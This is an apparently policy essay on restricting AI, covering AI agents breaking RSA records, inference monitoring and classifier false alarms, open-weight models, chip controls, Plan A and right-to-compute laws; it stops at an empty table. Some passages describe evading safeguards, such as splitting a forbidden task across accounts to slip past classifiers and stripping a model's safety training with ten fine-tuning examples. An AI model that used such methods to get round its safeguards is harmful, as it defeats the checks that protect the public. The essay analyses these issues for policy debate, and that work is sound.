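The September 2026 RSA records show how hard it can be to separate defence from attack. The record for factoring a published RSA challenge number had stood at 829 binary digits since 2020. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition used its coding agent, Devin, to factor an 862-digit number. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor the 896-digit number mentioned at the start.

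According to Ivezic's account of the records, the agents took existing open-source software, adapted it to graphics chips and ran it on otherwise idle machines. They did not need a new mathematical method. Adapting such software well used to take specialists in both factoring and graphics chips, and the agents did much of that work.

By the standard formula for the fastest known factoring method, the 896-digit number takes about 7 times as much work as the 829-digit one, and a 1,024-digit key takes about 30 times as much work as the 896-digit number. Weis concluded that many organisations with large numbers of data-centre graphics chips could now break 1,024-digit keys. The same approach does not threaten 2,048-digit keys, the usual minimum today, because they would take roughly 35 billion times as much work as the new record.

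Standards bodies have advised against 1,024-bit keys for over a decade. Publishing the records helped defenders by giving anyone still using such a key a better reason to replace it. The same work also made attacks easier, because an attacker with enough chips no longer needs a team of specialists to prepare the software.

An access rule could not easily distinguish these uses. A request to make factoring software run faster on graphics chips looks like ordinary scientific programming. A classifier cannot distinguish a bank's public key from a challenge number unless the user reveals which it is or the number is on a list. Blocking every request about factoring would stop the researchers who warn about weak keys along with the attackers. Blocking would also not help once somebody had published the finished software, because anyone could then run it without an agent.

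The chips are harder to get than the agent. Someone who wants to break a 1,024-digit key still needs a large number of them for a long time, and a cloud company can see from its billing records who is using that many. In this case, limiting computing power would probably hinder an attacker more than limiting the agent.

### Monitoring what people ask

Fable's classifiers are a form of *inference monitoring*, which means checking how people use a model after it has been trained. Existing rules mostly ignore this stage. The EU, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, however people then use it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that a developer can make up for less training by having the model use more computation on each answer, for instance by making many attempts and choosing the best. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might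 then match one trained with 10²⁶. MIRI's draft treaty bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, so a model just under the limit could be much more capable than the drafters intended.

Ansari sorts 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or limiting inference by readiness. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products, a far better result than for the hardware mechanisms in Ansari's earlier paper. But this readiness depends on the company running the model cooperating and its users having no more than moderate skill. None of the 20 would be adequate against a state that runs the model itself and wants to hide what it is doing.

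Identity checks are also harder for inference than for training. A company that rents out thousands of chips for months has a few large customers it can get to know, while one that sells access to a model receives enormous numbers of small requests, many of them written by programs. An attacker can open several accounts and split a forbidden task into pieces that each look harmless, which is one reason Anthropic keeps traffic for 30 days.

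False alarms are a problem. When Fable launched, its safeguards interrupted just under 5% of sessions, or nearly 50,000 in every million. Suppose that one session in 10,000 came from a real attacker. Even if the classifiers caught all 100 attackers in a million sessions, about 99.8% of the interrupted sessions would be harmless. Switching a harmless user to a weaker model does little harm, but reporting that user to the police would do a lot, so a system that works tolerably for blocking may be unsuitable for prosecution.

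Monitoring also means reading what people write, including code their employers consider secret. Ansari cites work showing that checking each request raises more serious privacy problems than checking each training run, and finds that the law for such monitoring is less developed than the technology. Many customers might accept monitoring by a company they can leave, but would object if every company had to do it.

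### Models that anyone can download

An AI company can enforce access rules only while its model stays on its servers. Once people have an open-weight model on their own hardware, nobody can cut off their access with a written order, and the developer doesn't see their prompts.

How much this weakens access rules depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that their lag in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026. If the lag were the same for finding flaws, a downloadable model as good as April's Mythos Preview would have appeared around August, but the lag in cybersecurity may be longer. A direct comparison from the June dispute found that Kimi K2.7, a successor to the open-weight Kimi K2.5, could find the same flaws that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to find, and could write the same exploit. Those flaws were easy, so the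 result is little evidence that K2.7 could do the work that made Mythos exceptional, but an attacker doing routine work did not need Fable.

Even a short lag can help if defenders use it to repair software. Anthropic's classifier against copying is partly meant to lengthen the lag, because rivals can otherwise use a strong model's answers to train a weaker one and release it without safeguards.

A government could try to stop new open-weight models from appearing, as Plan A proposes for the years after 2030. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting these models without offering a supervised alternative would move the risk elsewhere. Only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those have centres that offer graphics chips. Organisations elsewhere can download a small model or send their data to a foreign company. If they can no longer download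 one, Gomes expects some to depend on foreign companies and others to turn to unofficial channels or suppliers outside Western rules, where hardly anyone can check what they do.

The evidence for this displacement is suggestive at best. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At around $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, a tiny part of the world's supply. The case shows that people evade controls, but they may still have obtained far fewer chips than they would have without the controls. Gomes also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Those tools were legal and easy to get, so the survey is a poor guide to what people would do if a model were illegal and hard to find.

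Supporters of restriction reply that safeguards on a downloaded model give little protection. They can be removed by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Gomes describes research in which fine-tuning on ten well-chosen examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, undid a model's safety training. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a few minutes of fine-tuning on a few dozen examples can remove even safeguards designed to resist it. Classifiers like Fable's don't help either, because anyone who runs the model at home can leave them out.

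Gomes answers that the ten-example attack also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI. That is a fair point against companies that offer fine-tuning carelessly. But OpenAI can inspect and refuse the examples a customer sends, and it can withdraw a model that proves unsafe. The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this after releasing the weights, so the supporters of restriction have the better argument on this point.

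One country's restriction would not bind developers elsewhere, and many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. Under the draft, a company would need permission to install a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

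The draft would leave existing Chinese models in circulation and probably allow the release of most new ones. But it would give Chinese officials a procedure for holding a model back, which could matter if the United States and China ever agreed to restrict the most dangerous models. Without such an agreement, an American ban on open weights would mainly lead people to download Chinese models instead.

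Gomes would rather control the chips that run models than the models themselves. The chips would keep secure records of what they did and limit the computing power available to any job whose owner could not prove that it followed the rules. People could then share model weights freely. But such chips are years away, and those already in people's computers would lack the feature. A rule that covered only data centres would still let people run a modified model at home. Extending it to gaming cards would mean that owners had to satisfy someone else's rules before using the full power of their own computers, as with a locked device.

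## Would enforcement create a danger greater than the one it prevents?

Whoever decides which jobs an AI chip may run has a say in much of what people do with computers. Some critics fear that a government would use this power to make itself impossible to remove, and they think that danger is at least as great as the danger from AI. In their view, more effective enforcement would make the danger greater.

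### The argument since 2000

In Wired (2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made a famous early case for giving up dangerous technologies. He worried that the products of genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building machines out of individual atoms and molecules) might copy themselves out of control. He wanted people to stop developing the most dangerous technologies, even if that meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

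Joy admitted that verifying compliance would be hard. Governments could mostly separate military nuclear work from civilian work, and they could measure the radioactivity from a bomb test. The new technologies would be mainly commercial, so governments would have to inspect ordinary companies on an unprecedented scale, and he expected people to resist the loss of privacy. He took hope from the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which was a poor example because it has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it.

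The inventor Ray Kurzweil shared Joy's fears but rejected the remedy. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he argued that banning whole fields would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to terrorists and other irresponsible people. He accepted narrower bans, for example on machines that can reproduce in the natural environment, and expected the police to need computer-assisted surveillance. He also liked a design in which tiny machines could copy themselves only with codes from a central server, similar to proposed AI chips that would stop working without a fresh licence.

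The philosopher Max More used the argument about tyranny against Joy in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He called voluntary relinquishment a utopian fantasy and thought that enforcing it would produce a "frightening dystopia". Kurzweil made the argument later, in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, where he wrote that only a worldwide totalitarian system could halt progress in these fields.

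The two sides were closer on the size of the danger than on the remedy. Joy cited one estimate that the risk of human extinction was at least 30%, and quoted Kurzweil as giving humanity "a better than even chance" of surviving. Kurzweil thought the danger might be very large, but he opposed broad bans because he expected them to increase the danger.

Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, considered the danger of too little enforcement in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagined a world in which anyone could make an atomic bomb at home from a few common materials. If one person in a million wanted to use one, a world of eight billion people would have 8,000 bombers. Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become much better at policing individuals and at cooperating with each other.

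Bostrom's most extreme remedy was near-universal surveillance. Everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, software would analyse the recordings, and officials would intervene when it raised an alarm. He did not recommend building it, and he recognised that it could help a tyranny last. But he thought weaker measures might not be enough for some inventions.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* supports drastic surveillance only where one person with few resources could do enormous damage. Training a frontier model still takes thousands of chips, so governments could police it without watching everyone. If better methods ever made it possible to train one on a home computer, AI would come much closer to meeting that condition. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander admits that preventing this permanently might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions".

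*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on Bostrom's idea, objects that the people who steer technology have motives besides improving the world, and that a dangerous technology may protect against other dangers. A reader agreed with both points but replied that people can still sometimes be fairly confident that a particular way of steering technology would do good.

In a 2023 post for the Technology Liberation Front, the policy analyst Adam Thierer warned of "an all-out war on computation". He argued that some pundits and policymakers were about to replace a hypothetical existential risk, powerful AI, with a very real one, authoritarian control of computing and science. Authoritarian governments do exist, but a permanent one that owes its power to rules about AI is as hypothetical as superintelligence, so both sides are making forecasts.

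### Uranium, Xanax and cocaine

The essay *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, posted by dsj, explains why it is misleading to compare chip controls to uranium controls. Supporters of chip controls often make this comparison, and few people find uranium controls oppressive. In large quantities, uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can make sure that a power station's fuel goes only into electricity without knowing what people do with the electricity. An AI chip is a general-purpose machine, so to find out whether someone is using it dangerously, inspectors have to look at what that person is doing.

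The essay's author, who played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a technical method that would block only the most dangerous uses without intruding on anyone else's privacy, and concluded that there was probably no such method. The author still accepts some export controls and identity checks on customers, but objects to strict control of the world's computing power because it would give great power to whoever was in charge, at a time when many democracies are weakening. The author thinks the resulting risk of permanent authoritarian rule is probably much greater than the risk such control would remove.

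This argument is stronger against some rules than others. Inspectors could enforce a limit on the size of training runs by checking power use and connection speeds, without reading anyone's questions to a chatbot. A rule about inference is more intrusive because it concerns what people use a finished model for. The uranium comparison would fit even worse if governments also had to control inference, as MIRI's drafters thought they eventually might.

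In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander instead compares Plan A's chip rules to the American rules on controlled medicines such as the anxiety drug Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections, and pharmacists enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. A month's supply still costs about $14. The rules cause a lot of paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages, but they have not turned the United States into a police state. Alexander expects chip factories to be even easier to regulate, because there are fewer of them and bigger companies own them.

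He estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden to about the 95th, and raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent. The price per unit of chip performance falls by about 30% a year, so a 5% increase would offset about seven weeks of that decline. He also concedes two drawbacks for ordinary users, the possible tax on consumer hardware and the end of new open-weight models.

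Alexander also describes how drug laws can go wrong. The ban on cocaine led to no-knock police raids, street searches, sniffer dogs at airports and violent cartels abroad. The same American law covers Xanax, but legal suppliers meet most of the demand for it, while people who want cocaine for pleasure have to buy it from criminals.

Data-centre chips would be easier to control than open-weight models. A few factories sell the chips to large companies that want to stay within the law, whereas anyone could copy a forbidden model for free. Plan A avoids the raids by leaving existing models alone, but a government that decided it could not tolerate one of those models would have to search for copies.

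The Xanax comparison also partly supports the critics, since officials keep a record of every patient who buys the drug. Most people accept this because the record covers only a few kinds of medicine, but a record of how people use AI would cover far more of their lives.

### Who could read what people ask an AI?

Under Plan A, governments would check data centres partly with optical taps, which copy the data passing through fibre-optic cables. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay that approves of some other parts of the plan, objects that officials could read the data as plain text. Plan A predicts that nearly the whole economy will run on AI, so the taps would show governments nearly everything. People use AI to run businesses and plan election campaigns, and without new open-weight models they would have no equally good private alternative.

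Plan A does promise some consumers *zero data retention*, meaning that AI companies would not store their questions or the answers. According to the essay, the plan would allow at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide to run on these terms. Up to 100 million would run under a weaker, probabilistic form of the promise, and up to 100 billion would have no such protection. The fully private share would be about a millionth of the total, and less than 1% of the computing capacity that existed at the end of 2025.

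The essay also calls the privacy promise "completely detachable". The plan deters the United States and China from leaving the deal by letting each destroy the other's chips, but it has nothing similar to make either government respect privacy, so either could drop the promise and keep the taps. Alexander similarly worries that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban on open-weight models, which concentrates power, without the duty to publish research, which spreads it.

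In the discussion under *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a commenter called Thane turned this into a general argument. For every plan to control AI and spread power, there is another that differs only in leaving the power with the people who carry it out. Thane thinks those people would always choose the second plan, and that only a complete shutdown of AI development could avoid the problem. "Always" is too strong, because governments sometimes accept limits on their own power, usually when voters, courts or rivals can punish them for refusing. But Thane's argument shows that good intentions are not enough, and that a plan's supporters need to explain who could punish a government for dropping the safeguards.

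Some readers thought the essay exaggerated the change. The US government can already, in theory, read conversations with any model that runs on a large company's servers, so one reader argued that people would lose only the models they run themselves, which few people use. Another replied that the government now needs a good reason to suspect wrongdoing before it can demand such records, whereas Plan A would give it access through the hardware. The second argument is better, because a company can challenge a demand for records in court and count how many it gets, while a government with access through the hardware could read conversations without telling anyone.

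Private computing may also protect people who never use it. When many law-abiding people encrypt their messages, the police cannot treat encryption as a sign of guilt, and anyone who becomes a target can start using it. The essay's author makes the same case for open-weight models but thinks they are unlikely to survive a period of very rapid AI progress, whether or not anyone adopts Plan A.

One of the plan's authors was willing to drop the ban on open-weight models, and replied in the comments that far more AI use could then be private too. Another reader objected that without the ban, terrorists would use such models to engineer pandemics. The author agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but hoped that better defences would prevent the worst. By the author's own account, the extra privacy would bring some extra risk of catastrophe.

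Alexander replies to the critics that AI companies already monitor their users. In February 2026 a gunman killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account months earlier for posts about gun violence, and about a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police. The company's leaders decided that the posts did not show a credible plan for imminent violence. Alexander points out that Plan A's promise of zero data retention would end such monitoring for the consumers it covers. The case shows that privacy is already weak, but it gives little reason to make government access easier, and the monitoring did not prevent the killings.

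### Function creep

After the shooting, Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI's executives to discuss when the company should report people to the police. OpenAI had been monitoring customers to enforce its own rules, and a government was now interested in using the same monitoring for law enforcement. This is an example of *function creep*, the spread of a power or monitoring system to purposes beyond the one that justified it.

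Other monitoring systems have also grown beyond their stated purpose. In 2020 Singapore introduced TraceTogether to trace people's Covid-19 contacts, and ministers said that officials would use the data only for that. In January 2021 the government admitted that the police could also demand the data for criminal investigations, and it emerged that they had done so in a murder case. A British law of 2000 regulated covert surveillance by public bodies, and ministers defended such powers mainly as a way to fight terrorism and serious crime. In 2008 a council in Dorset used the law to follow a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived near the school they had applied to.

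In a more recent case, the US government used export powers to issue an order against Claude Fable that cut off Americans too.

These cases suggest that a government would likely end up using a chip-monitoring system for other purposes, but they are much weaker evidence that this would lead to lasting tyranny. Singapore's parliament restricted police use of the tracing data to serious crimes, a British tribunal ruled against the council, and the US government lifted its order after 18 days. But in each case, people found out what officials were doing and could object. Function creep is more dangerous where the monitoring is secret or the courts are weak.

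Plan A's scope would grow over time. Alexander describes a later stage in which AI-driven industry operates only in special economic zones, where all the governments in the deal can monitor it. This is meant to keep one country from outgrowing the others and to stop anyone from using new medical technology to make biological weapons. The plan also includes a heavy tax on AI that persuades people, which *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* describes as an idea its writers "don't love". The plan announces these powers in advance, so they are not function creep in themselves. But somebody would have to decide what counts as persuasion, and a government facing an election would have a strong interest in that decision.

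Governments could also misuse the power to destroy each other's chips. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a scenario in which China's economy comes to depend less on AI chips than America's does. China might then gain by starting a round of mutual chip destruction for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show whether missiles are on their way. No comparable instrument detects dangerous AI, so a government would have to rely on experts who often disagree, and its rival could not easily tell a real alarm from a pretext.

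The plan has few rules for settling such disputes. In its example, set in 2031, American regulators want to ban a new training method that Chinese regulators consider safe. The two countries' presidents bargain, shout and threaten each other until they agree on a ban. One of the plan's authors said in the comments that the team would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one.

### Would an AI race concentrate power even more?

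Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argues that Plan A puts too much weight on the danger from companies and too little on the danger from governments. In his view, the worst horrors in history came more often from states than from commerce. He also thinks the plan's inspections would be good at catching a country that broke the deal but would do little to stop a government from abusing its new powers.

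The AI Futures Project replies that the US government already has most of these powers. The president can take over a company's work under emergency production laws or block its models with export controls, and officials can see what happens inside data centres if they want to. The group argues that the taps would spread power by letting the public and foreign governments see what only American officials can see now. A commenter objected that a government that uses such powers today loses political support and may lose in court. One of the plan's authors conceded that Plan A would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and called this "a genuine downside" for anyone who expects them to behave badly.

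The authors' main defence of Plan A is that an unregulated race would be worse. They expect such a race to leave one company or government so far ahead that nobody could resist it. Under Plan A, they predict that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. One of them argued in the comments that surveillance would also be worse on the other likely paths, except perhaps a complete shutdown, because fewer companies and countries would have the best AI and the public would know less about it.

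If the authors are right about how powerful AI will become, this is a strong answer to anyone who wants no controls at all. It is a weaker answer to someone who would accept the duty to publish research but not the taps or the ban on open-weight models. The answer also assumes the leader would keep its lead. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts America's lead over China at about eight months and leaves open whether it will grow or shrink.

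### A comparison in numbers

Both sides agree that strict controls have some benefits and some dangers, so the question is which are larger. A control is worth having if:

(fall in the chance of catastrophe × loss from catastrophe) > (rise in the chance of lasting tyranny × loss from tyranny) + ordinary costs

The ordinary drawbacks of enforcement include inspections, higher prices and slower research. The monitoring equipment would cost fairly little. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about Plan A, report an estimate of less than $10 billion for the first equipment, and perhaps 0.1 to 1% added to the price of each new data centre.

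The following numbers are invented to show how the comparison works. Suppose that a catastrophe and a lasting tyranny would each be a loss of 100 units. A control reduces the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 6% and raises the chance of tyranny by 3 percentage points:

- Benefit: 0.04 × 100 = 4 units
- Harm: 0.03 × 100 = 3 units
- Net benefit: 1 unit, so the control is worth having if its ordinary costs are below that

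If the control is only half as effective, it reduces the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 8%. The benefit falls to 2 units while the harm stays at 3, so the control does more harm than good. The table shows how other changes affect the result.

| Assumption | Benefit | Harm | Net result before ordinary costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works as hoped | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Half as effective | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Even chance of full or half effect | 3 | 3 | 0 |
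| Catastrophe risk starts at 5% and falls to 3% | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Tyranny is one and a half times as bad as catastrophe | 4 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

The harm stays the same when the control is half as effective because the government would still have all the monitoring equipment and legal powers. This assumption is reasonable if the control falls short for reasons that better monitoring could not fix, such as researchers failing to make AI safe in the time they gain. If it falls short because the monitoring is poor, that monitoring would also be less useful to a tyrant, so the harm would be lower too.

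### The disputed inputs

Much of the disagreement is about the starting risk. Ramez Naam, a critic of Plan A, thinks its proposals violate at least the spirit of the American constitution's protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. He considers runaway AI a smaller danger than oppression by existing governments, though he says he would change his mind if he saw evidence that AI could improve very quickly and escape human control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, believes everyone will probably die if AI development continues on its present course. Naam and Mowshowitz could therefore agree on every other number in the table and still reach opposite conclusions.

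Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, doesn't know which of them is right. He would side with the critics if he were confident that AI would remain a normal technology, and would be closer to Plan A if he expected superintelligence by 2030. He suggests that both sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as a terrible pandemic or unemployment above 25%, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of those signs appear.

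We can estimate what this would achieve using the same invented numbers. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, or harmless, with no risk. The average risk is 10%, and a control that reduces 20% to 12% lowers the average to 6%, as before. Waiting for a perfectly reliable warning would keep the whole benefit of 4 units and halve the harm to 1.5, since nobody would impose the control if AI turned out to be harmless. The net benefit would rise from 1 to 2.5. But if the warning came too late half the time, the benefit would fall to 2 while the harm stayed at 1.5, leaving a net benefit of 0.5, which is worse than acting at once. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep such an agreement, because people have already ignored many supposed warning signs.

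People who take the danger seriously disagree about how well a pause would work. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok asks what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Claude Mythos safe. Krier similarly thinks people would understand AI much less today if development had stopped at GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, replies that the plan would pause development only after AI had reached the level of top human experts, when there would be far more to learn from it.

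Nate Soares of MIRI doubts Plan A for the opposite reason. He expects that people working with AI to make it safe will settle on wrong answers and then press ahead. He thinks the plan is valuable mainly because it might produce enough evidence to persuade world leaders to stop altogether. Soares wants much stricter limits, but he agrees with some of the critics that Plan A would probably not work as written.

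It is also unclear whether permanent tyranny and extinction would be equally bad. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* argues that a permanent tyranny could be worse than having no future at all, because of the suffering it might cause. But extinction is irreversible, while many tyrannies have ended. AI might remove the usual ways they end, since a ruler with loyal machines would not have to worry about soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd.

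The formula leaves out another risk of delay. Alexander points out that advanced AI might help prevent nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, so delaying it would leave people exposed to those dangers for longer. If the delay raised the risk from them by 1 percentage point, it would cancel the whole net benefit in the first row of the table.

The rise in the chance of tyranny is the least certain input. The historical cases of function creep suggest it is above zero, but nobody can measure whether it is 0.3 points or 10. At 0.3 points, even the half-effective control would be worth having, provided its ordinary costs were below 1.7 units. At 10 points, the control would not be worth having even if it eliminated the risk of catastrophe.

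### Compared with what?

How much a control raises the chance of tyranny also depends on what would happen without it. Suppose the chance is 1% today and would be 4% under Plan A, the 3-point rise in the example. If an unregulated race would raise it to 3% anyway, the plan would cause only 1 point of the rise, and its net benefit would be 3 units instead of 1. If the race would raise it to 6%, Plan A would reduce both dangers.

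Mowshowitz accuses Naam of comparing Plan A with a world where AI develops at full speed and nothing goes seriously wrong. The complaint is fair, because critics who expect AI to become very powerful also have to explain who would control it. *Introducing Plan A* similarly asks opponents what they expect the government to do once a crisis is obvious, and whether they would prefer the result.

Supporters, too, have to compare Plan A with a realistic alternative. The United States already regulates AI chips and has blocked a model, so the alternative may not be an unregulated race. If lighter measures would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 8% anyway, Plan A's added benefit is only the fall from 8% to 6%. If it also raised the chance of tyranny by 3 points more than the lighter measures would, it would be a mistake. Supporters should also judge the version that governments would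 probably carry out, which might include the taps but not the promised privacy protections.

Alexander does not expect anyone to adopt Plan A before 2028 or 2029, when he thinks the danger will be much clearer. He believes that by then governments will probably have imposed most of the plan's drawbacks anyway, for worse reasons. If he is right, the plan would add little to the risk of tyranny. But governments can quickly reverse measures they take in a panic, as the United States did with its order against Fable. A treaty with inspectors, taps and off-switches would be much harder to undo, because each country would fear that the other was using the end of the deal to get ahead.

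## Which restrictions could be justified, and what could replace them?

Under Montana's Right to Compute Act, the government must prove that any restriction on privately owning or using computing for lawful purposes is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest" (Montana Code Annotated, *Right to compute*, 2025). This test does not require anyone to estimate the chance of tyranny. The governor signed the act on 16 April 2025 (Montana Free Press, *2025 Capitol Tracker*, 2025).

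### What the government has to prove

Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) describes a *compelling* interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public". Its four examples are requiring operators of AI-run critical infrastructure to write a risk policy, stopping fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, and dealing with nuisances from data centres. The list is not exhaustive, so preventing mass deaths would surely qualify.

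*Demonstrably necessary* means that the government needs evidence that the danger is real and that the limit would reduce it. The definition of a compelling interest also requires that no less restrictive measure would work. A *narrowly tailored* rule covers little besides the danger. A rule for data centres with 10,000 or more H100s might be narrow enough, but a rule for every computer that can run an AI model would cover most phones.

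American courts apply a similar test, *strict scrutiny*, to laws that restrict speech because of its content, but the quality of evidence they require varies. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The state's studies linked the games to aggression but did not show that the games caused it, and the Court wrote that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". A year earlier it had upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful activities, relying on the government's judgment that such help would free the groups' resources for violence. The evidence about future AI is at least as indirect as the evidence about video games, but the feared harm is closer to terrorism, so a judge could reasonably follow either case.

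The word "lawful" leaves a gap in the Act's protection. Its sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, summarized the Act as "Everything is legal except for what's not", according to *Right to compute laws may be coming to your state this year*. If Montana criminalized possession of a certain model, prosecutors could argue that running it was no longer a lawful purpose and that the test did not apply. A court might reject that argument because accepting it would leave the right with little force against the legislature.

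Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would not block any of the large proposals for limiting AI. It does not change federal law, so Congress could still ratify a treaty or license chips, and a later Montana legislature could repeal it. The Act also does little about loss of control. The bill's title originally called for shutdown capabilities at AI-run critical infrastructure, but lawmakers replaced that with a risk management policy, which the operator can write after switching the system on.

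### Which other states have passed or rejected such laws

Montana appears to be the only state that has enacted the full test. Arizona passed a narrower law in 2025, *HB 2342*, under which cities and counties may not stop anyone from lawfully using computing power at home. It extends an earlier law that protected people who run, at home, blockchain software, the record-keeping system behind cryptocurrencies.

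Arizona's governor vetoed a broader bill on 19 June 2026. It would have let state agencies regulate AI or computing only where the legislature had told them to address a specific harm, and only by the least restrictive means. According to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2592*, the governor considered the bill redundant and a barrier to responsible use of AI.

New Hampshire has turned down two right-to-compute measures. In January 2026, the House killed a constitutional amendment that a committee had voted against 17–0 (FastDemocracy's *relating to the right to compute*). The House passed an ordinary bill on the Montana model in March, but on 14 May the Senate sent it for further study (New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute*, 2026), which normally ends a bill's chances in the second year of a session. Of the 108 people who submitted views to the legislature,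 96 opposed the bill and 11 supported it (NH Cornerstone's *HB1124*, 2026). People who submit comments are not a representative sample of the public, but the bill's supporters clearly had not built much of a following.

An Ohio House committee approved an amended version of the state's right-to-compute bill on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* lists no vote by the full House, and the bill will lapse unless it passes by the end of December. Similar bills in South Carolina and Virginia were not moving in late April, according to Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026). An Idaho bill failed in committee, and South Dakota lawmakers were considering one, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across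 the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*.

The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* is weaker than Montana's version. It would bind towns and state agencies but exempts the legislature. It also defines a compelling interest as one that the government cannot achieve "without burdening" lawful computing. Montana's government must show that no lighter burden would work. Ohio's would only have to show that some burden was unavoidable, and then argue about how closely the restriction was tailored to that interest.

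### Do these laws mainly protect data centres?

Leslie Zellers calls the bills "a coordinated effort by special interests" in Truthout's *As Cities Try to Regulate Data Centers, More States Work to Block*. She is a lawyer at the Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes state laws that take power from local governments. Most of the bills follow the *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts laws for state legislators. ALEC seems to have copied the model from Montana's law, which is nearly identical and was signed by the governor four months before ALEC adopted the model in August 2025.

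The dispute is most concrete in Ohio. Speaking for an environmental group, Rutschilling (2026) told senators in *Interested Party Testimony* that one very large data centre uses one to five million gallons of water a day. Under the Ohio bill, a town that wanted to restrict one would have to prove a compelling interest in court, and the bill does not list protecting the local water supply as one. It does list "remediating" public nuisances from computing infrastructure, so a town whose wells had run dry might win. But "remediating" suggests repairing damage that has already happened, while Montana's list also covers preventing a nuisance.

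The sponsors answer that the right belongs to everyone. Zolnikov's argument, quoted in Schmauch's *Groundbreaking ‘Right to Compute’ legislation signed into law*, begins "Computation is speech", which is a broader claim than the federal appeals court allowed in the 2026 case about gun files. In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault describe a family that needs special approval to run its home server. They discuss California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. They concede that its computing thresholds would have applied only to the largest developers, but they fear that a later law would lower them.

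In *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (James Madison Institute, 2025), Barkley adds that the law forbids only broad bans on tools, and that fraud and harassment stay illegal. Some of his evidence is poor. For example, he writes that Britain requires identification to access the internet, but British law requires age checks only for pornography and some other content.

Other supporters' arguments strengthen the critics' case. Reason Foundation's *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute* (2025) objects to the nuisance exception because hostile towns might use it against data centres, and argues that the country needs more data centres. Lawson (2025), in *Positioning Ohio as a National Leader in AI*, recommends the bill as a way to attract the industry. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include some of the largest technology companies, supports New Hampshire's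 bill in *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026).

The critics are mostly right about the wording. A law that protects all "computational resources" gives the most protection to whoever owns the most of them. States that want to shield data centres can also do so openly. West Virginia has banned local rules on them, citing cyberattacks and competition with China, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026). A legislature mainly worried about laptops and home servers could copy Arizona, whose law covers only computing inside the home.

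### The test applied to the five levels

The test is still a good way to compare restrictions, whatever its sponsors' motives. In the table, "passes" means that, on present evidence, the restriction could meet Montana's standard if that standard also applied to national governments.

| Level | Risk it could reduce | Ways round it | Cost to ordinary users | Can a government undo it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
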